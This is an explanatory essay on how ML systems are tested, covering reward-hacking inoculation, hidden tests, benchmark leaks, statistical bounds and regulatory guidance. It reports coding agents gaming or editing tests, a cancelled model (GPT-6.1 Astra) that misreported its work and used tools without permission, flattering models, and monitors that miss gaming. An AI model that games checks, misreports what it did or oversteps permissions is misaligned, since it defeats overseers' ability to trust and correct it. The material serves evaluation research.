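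This experiment trained the model to imitate finished examples, whereas a coding agent in reinforcement learning discovers how to game the tests on its own. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small arithmetic testbed in which models can either solve a puzzle or tamper with the check. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gamed the check nearly 100% of the time while the prompt contained an inoculating sentence, and almost entirely stopped when the researchers removed it.

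In such cases the model still has the habit, and certain prompts can trigger it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured this on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After ordinary training on gamed solutions, the model wrote fixed answers into its code on 96.3% of new problems. A version of inoculation that mixed in clean examples cut the rate to 4.9%. But when a user typed the training instruction, or something close to it, the rate rose to 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model given the same instruction. Replacing the instruction with a special token that users cannot type brought the rate down to 29.7%. On another model, Gemma, the rate was still 73.7% after the same replacement.

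In research published in 2025, Anthropic used inoculation against gaming in its production reinforcement learning. It has also used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes cite later work that found inoculation protects only partly against gaming in reinforcement learning. Inoculation limits what a model learns from a bad reward, but the code that earned the reward is still wrong.

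### Hidden tests and stricter graders

The most direct repair is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. If a program gives wrong answers on a share f of all inputs, the chance that it passes k hidden tests chosen at random is

(1 − f)^k

Program B fails on almost every input, so one hidden test will nearly always expose it. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes three hidden tests 86% of the time, but passes 60 only 5% of the time. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand still passes 60 tests 94% of the time. Hidden tests are therefore good at catching lists of memorised answers but often miss rare failures, which may be the dangerous ones.

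Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming on the impossible tasks. It also lowered performance on the ordinary versions, presumably because agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not change them. This restored ordinary performance and reduced gaming, particularly for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed by editing tests, but it did not stop other kinds of gaming.

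Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop also reduced gaming. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for everything else gives the same score to an agent that reports an impossible task and one that simply fails.

A second model can also read the agent's work and look for gaming. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86% to 89% of the gamed solutions to short problems, but only 42% to 65% of those in larger projects. A monitor with that detection rate is useful for warnings but risky as part of a reward. In the invented hard task with two correct and ten gamed solutions, a monitor that catches 60% of the gaming would leave four gamed solutions and two correct ones. Most of the reward would still go to gaming, specifically the kinds the monitor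 misses.

Tests also don't measure much of what makes software good. A change can produce the right output but be too tangled for anyone to modify safely later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark that assesses whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge a change (accept it into the project). The researchers' company, Cognition, makes coding agents and launched the benchmark in June 2026.

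In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent receives a real open-source project and one problem to fix. Graders then run hidden tests and apply a checklist, written by maintainers, of whether the change behaves correctly, preserves what worked before, builds cleanly, and follows the project's conventions. Program B might pass its tests, but no maintainer would accept it.

In October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which also assesses whether a maintainer would merge the change. A low score on such a benchmark does not measure how often models game the tests, because a maintainer may reject a genuine attempt for poor style. The checklist is closer to what users need than a few visible tests, but it is still a proxy. If developers trained models heavily on it, the models could learn to satisfy the checklist as GPT-4o learned to satisfy its users.

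### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, but in September 2026 it cancelled a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of the company's own alignment tests. It had planned to release Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

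*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help, so a test of finished work alone would have favoured its release.

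Nobody has established that a wrong reward caused these faults. It is plausible because a reward for finishing tasks would favour an agent that doesn't stop to ask, and a grader that relies on the agent's own report would favour a flattering report. But a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions, whatever the reward. OpenAI could test the reward explanation by retraining the model with a reward that penalises both faults, changing nothing else, and checking whether the faults disappear.

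That summer, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. But GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on the same kinds of behaviour, so stricter thresholds can't be the whole reason for the cancellation. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

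## What testing before deployment can and cannot find

A test exposes a fault only if it includes the conditions in which the fault appears and counts the resulting behaviour as an error. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the results of alignment tests. In April 2025, however, it had released the flattering GPT-4o update because of an A/B test that included plenty of flattery but scored it as success. The held-out tests of the COVID-19 detectors would have counted a wrong diagnosis as an error, but all their images came from the same sources as the training data.

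The table compares nine kinds of test, starting roughly with those that reveal least.

| Test | Exposes underfitting? | Exposes overfitting? | Exposes a wrong cost function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error and learning curves | If it raises the average error | If validation error is well above training error | No |
| Held-out test | If it raises the average error | Memorised examples, but not shortcuts shared by both sets | Not if it uses the training label |
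| Results by subgroup and condition | In groups that the data identify | If a shortcut fails within a group | Not if it uses the training label |
| External validation | In conditions found at the new site | If a shortcut fails there | Not if both sites use the same label |
| Stress tests with altered or simulated inputs | In conditions that testers create | If testers alter the shortcut | Only if testers make the proxy and the goal conflict |
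| Second outcome measure | Only in the cases collected | Only in the cases collected | If the new measure is closer to the goal |
| Expert trials | If experts try the right cases | If experts try the right cases | If experts judge by the real goal |
| Silent running | In conditions that occur during the run | In conditions that occur during the run | Only with a separate record of the real outcome |
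| Staged release | If failures are common enough to appear early | If failures are common enough to appear early | Only if staff measure more than the proxy |

### Tests on data the developers already have

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples, with one line for training data and one for validation data. If the lines level off close together at a high error, the model underfits, and more data of the same kind will not help. If training error is low and validation error is much higher, the model overfits, and more data usually narrows the gap. The curves are easy to produce, but they show only average error. They would probably have looked normal for both the hospital score trained on spending and the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms.

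A held-out test gives a fairer estimate if the developers never see the data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a US defence research centre, recommends that a separate evaluator keep the test set. Developers who must pass an unseen test have a reason to check their own work more strictly, for instance by holding out whole categories of data, such as an entire flu season or all the strongest storms, instead of random examples.

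Breaking the results down by subgroup can expose faults that the average hides, as separate scores for each hospital did for the pneumonia model. Testers can do this even when they do not know how common each condition will be in use, but small groups give imprecise results. With 50 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a fall to 85% is hard to distinguish from chance. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to collect more cases from it. The data must also record the condition being compared. For example, testers cannot compare scanners if the hospital did not note which one took each image.

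### Tests that add new conditions

External validation tests a model under conditions that its developers did not choose. Adding sites usually helps more than adding cases from one site. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 90% but varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test on 10,000 images from one hospital then estimates the average with a standard error of 5 points, almost all of it due to the choice of hospital. Testing 100 images at each of ten hospitals takes a tenth as many images and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

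In a stress test, testers alter the inputs, for example by adding noise to an image, changing the lighting or, as with the COVID-19 detectors, swapping the side markers on two X-rays. Engineers usually test conventional equipment at selected points and assume that it behaves smoothly between them, but a machine-learning model may work at two neighbouring points and fail somewhere in between, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case by using each test result to choose the next input.

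Simulation lets testers create dangerous situations safely, but its results depend on what the simulator includes. Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors. The Department of Defense expects simulators approved for conventional systems to need approval again before testers use them for AI.

Stress tests mostly expose faults that someone has anticipated. They can reveal a wrong cost function if testers create cases, such as the impossible coding tasks, in which the proxy conflicts with the real goal.

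### Tests of the goal itself

The surest way to find a wrong cost function is to score the model against a different measure of success, as researchers did when they compared hospital spending scores with patients' illnesses. A Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers earn more for detecting more attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable, even though its detection rate looks excellent. A cost function that includes false alarms may still weigh them differently than the commanders who will use the detector would. The guidebook advises testers to find out exactly which number the developers are optimising and compare it with what the mission requires.

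Experts can recognise bad results that no automatic score measures, but they see few cases. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200, an expert who holds 100 typical conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Experts find more problems when they test the cases where they expect trouble. Their findings must also count in the release decision, which did not happen with the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

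In silent running, as with the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, the new model runs on real operational data, but nobody acts on its outputs. This tests the model on inputs with real delays and missing values, without its mistakes harming anyone. However, a run from June to August does not test the model in winter. Silent running also cannot show how people will respond to the model, for example that an operator might stop watching the road because the car usually drove well.

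Silent running is less informative when the model's action would have changed what happened next. If a silent driving system would have braked and the human driver did not, the recording shows a disagreement but not which choice was safer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes autonomous vehicle systems that selectively record such disagreements, leaving less data to sort through.

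A staged release gives an update to a small share of users first. If an update seriously harmed one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users each week, releasing it to 1% of them would harm about 500 people in the first week instead of 50,000. Five hundred cases are enough to reveal the fault, but only if the company looks for that harm, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test. A small first stage can also miss a fault. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000.

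### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can conclude that its rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

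Showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and the count starts again whenever the model is retrained.

Uber's fleet had driven its Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If none of those trips had ended in a serious collision, the rule of three would have put the rate of serious collisions below about one in 17,000 trips. But that bound would have applied to the software and its operators together, and would have been little evidence of how safe the software was alone or with an operator who was watching a television show.

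Rare conditions cause a different problem. If a condition makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, the chance that a random test of 1,000 items contains no example of it is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a condition occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs, a model that fails every time it occurs loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. On a test of about 1,000 items, the score of a model that is 90% accurate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice the loss. A test needs about 3,000 random items to have a 95% chance of including the condition at least once.

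Measuring how a model performs in a rare condition takes a lot of data. To show that the model fails in fewer than 5% of such cases, testers need about 60 of them without a failure. If the condition occurs in one input in 1,000, they would have to draw roughly 60,000 random inputs to get that many. Collecting 60 cases deliberately takes much less work, but testers must know that the condition exists.

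These calculations apply only to the conditions that the test samples. Suppose that a share s of the inputs in use comes from conditions absent from the source of the test data. The test sets no limit on the failure rate there, which could be 100%, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

Suppose 1% of the inputs a model receives in deployment are of kinds missing from the test data. The model could fail on all of them, so 3,000 tests without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate in deployment is at most 1.1%. Three million tests lower that bound only to 1.0%. The share of inputs that are of missing kinds cannot be estimated from the test data. Conditions that are in the test data can also become more common in deployment. If a model always fails on a condition that makes up 1 in 1,000 test items, this lowers its test accuracy by 0.1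 percentage points, but at a new location where the condition makes up 1 in 20 inputs, it lowers accuracy by 5 points.

The test cases must also be independent. If a team takes 3,000 video frames from 30 drives, and all the frames from one drive tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more than 30 independent trials. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 10%, not 0.1%.

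### Leaked answers and worn-out benchmarks

A held-out test becomes less reliable when information about it reaches the model or its developers. Repeated use makes it less reliable because the best of many scores is partly luck. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors, the best of them should score about 92.4% on a 1,000-item test. Leaked answers also make the test less reliable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to use new data for the next test once developers have received the test data, even if the developers received it to run the evaluation themselves.

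Leaked answers can lead developers to retire a test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this set of 500 coding problems in August 2024, after engineers had screened them for faulty tests. The problems and their solutions come from public software projects, which AI companies also use as training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

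To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced details of a fix when the prompt gave little more than the problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly request, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

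Many of the tests were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no knowledge of the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, so further gains were increasingly likely to reflect exposure to the benchmark instead of skill.

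OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 10% of the total. Some of the tests let incomplete solutions pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

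In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would record known flaws, unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

### Why reuse often does little damage

Reusing a test without leaking its answers usually does much less harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their models repeatedly against one set of data, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

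*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections. The researchers followed the original procedures closely to build the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas overfitting to the old test would have made the gains on the new one smaller. The researchers attribute the fall to slightly harder images. The old tests were still good for choosing between models, but they overstated how accurate the models would be on new images, which matters for safety claims because those depend on the actual error rate.

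In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against using test data to tune models. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by their test-set scores. This raised average accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When they tuned every type of model this way, only two pairs changed places in the rankings, and the best model always stayed the same. But when they tuned only one type this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases.

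Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings per run and note that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. A related problem is *overtuning*, where further tuning improves the validation score but makes the model worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of tuning runs, but in about 10% the loss was at least as large as the entire gain from tuning.

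One explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks while checking their progress on validation data. A second agent then received a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), along with the training data but not the validation data. It largely matched the first agent's results. So short a message has little room for accidents of the validation set. If M different descriptions are possible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the validation error and the true error is, for all of them,

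gap ≤ √[ln(2M/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of validation examples and the error on each lies between 0 and 1. The bound grows slowly with M because M appears inside a logarithm. The researchers also ran agents that learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 attempts, the same reasoning guarantees with 95% confidence that even the seventh improvement's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the truth.

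The coding agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. The reassuring studies mostly concern people, or automatic searches with no incentive to exploit the test, so they may be a poor guide to coding agents that have learned to pursue a score by any available means.

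Reusing a test reveals far less about its answers than leaking it does. A single score on a 500-item test has 501 possible values, so it gives developers at most about 9 bits of information, whereas a leaked copy contains every answer. Keeping the answers private is therefore more important than limiting how often developers see a score, although it is best to do both.

### What official guidance asks for

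The Department of Defense's guidebook advises government test teams to check whether the training and test data cover the system's whole intended mission, and to plan tests across that full range. After a deliberate change to a model, the test data may need updating and the model may need to be validated again. The guidebook also recommends measuring performance continuously after deployment and setting thresholds that trigger intervention. This would require the department to keep test teams and equipment that it might otherwise give up once a system enters service. For autonomous weapons, a binding directive requires a review before fielding to confirm that testing was adequate and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

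The National Academies committee put more weight on what happens after deployment. The Air Force traditionally tests whether a system meets its technical specification, then whether it works in realistic operations, and eventually declares it complete. The committee concluded that this process fails for AI because deployed models will certainly meet conditions missing from their training data. It wants aircraft and other platforms to record those conditions so that engineers can retrain the model and test the new version on both the old conditions and the new ones. In 2023, the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. Units near a front line may lack the bandwidth to send data home, so they might have to retrain and retest models themselves.

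US medical device rules bind manufacturers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for a stated intended use, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes, which may include retraining a model, without a new application each time. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These rules do not replace a hospital's test on its own patients.

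The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle the situation. Uber's software, for example, had no way to predict a jaywalker's path. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard requires developers to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk for each safety goal, along with test targets that show whether the system meets it. Developers must also consider foreseeable misuse. The standard also covers the period after release, when manufacturers watch for new hazards and reassess the risk. It is binding only where a regulator or a contract adopts it.

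### Safety claims when nobody can list every condition

Burton expresses a safety claim as a kind of contract. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees. For most uses, nobody can prove this for every possible input, so the practical version is a probability:

P(output meets the guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions) ≥ required level

Even writing the guarantees is difficult. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the car must detect one who is partly hidden, or how many times in a row the car may miss one.

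The probability also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which nobody can fully know for something as complex as driving. Burton therefore considers any measured failure rate an approximation and concludes that testing inputs and outputs will usually not be enough on its own. Developers also need evidence about why the model fails and how well their safeguards contain the failures. The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, because no theory predicts how they behave between and beyond the tested points.

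Testers who draw cases at random from real use do not need a list of conditions. Unknown conditions appear in the sample as often as they do in reality, and the 3/n bound covers them all. This is a strong argument for silent running. But the bound applies only to the time and place of the sample, and even a careful attempt to sample the same source again can fail. A rebuilt version of the ImageNet test followed the original procedure closely, and accuracy still fell by at least 11%. For very severe harms, testers may also need more cases than any developer can collect.

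Operating limits avoid part of this problem because developers enforce the assumptions instead of predicting whether they will hold. When Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, its engineers had far fewer conditions to consider. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing safety argument will be possible without such limits. But the system must detect when it has reached a limit and respond. A car can easily measure its speed, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove on after detecting a flooded lane.

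A fallback takes over when the main model seems unreliable. The Department of Defense describes *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor switches from the main model to a simpler and more dependable one. The monitor might check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen there, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the answer. Suppose the main model fails in a share f of cases and the monitor catches a share c of those failures in time. It also switches unnecessarily in a share a of the other cases, and the fallback fails with probability b. Then

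combined failure rate = f × (1 − c) + f × c × b + (1 − f) × a × b

Suppose the main model fails on 1% of inputs, the monitor catches 90% of those failures and raises false alarms on 2% of the other inputs, and the fallback fails 5% of the time it is used. The overall failure rate then drops from 1% to 0.24%. If the monitor catches only 30% of failures in unfamiliar conditions, the rate there is 0.81%, even if the main model still fails on only 1% of inputs. The monitor may well be weakest in the same conditions as the main model, since its designers had the same data. Testers must therefore test the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them as one system. If the fallback is a person, the guidebook calls for checks of attention, fatigue and reaction time, which Uber took for granted in its design.

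Monitoring after release can detect changes that no earlier test could include, but it takes time. A check with a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs about 1,200 cases with known outcomes. By then about 24 failures will have occurred instead of 12. This may be acceptable for a flu forecast or a coding assistant that people can correct. For a car, a single failure can be fatal, so monitoring can only supplement limits and fallbacks that work the first time.
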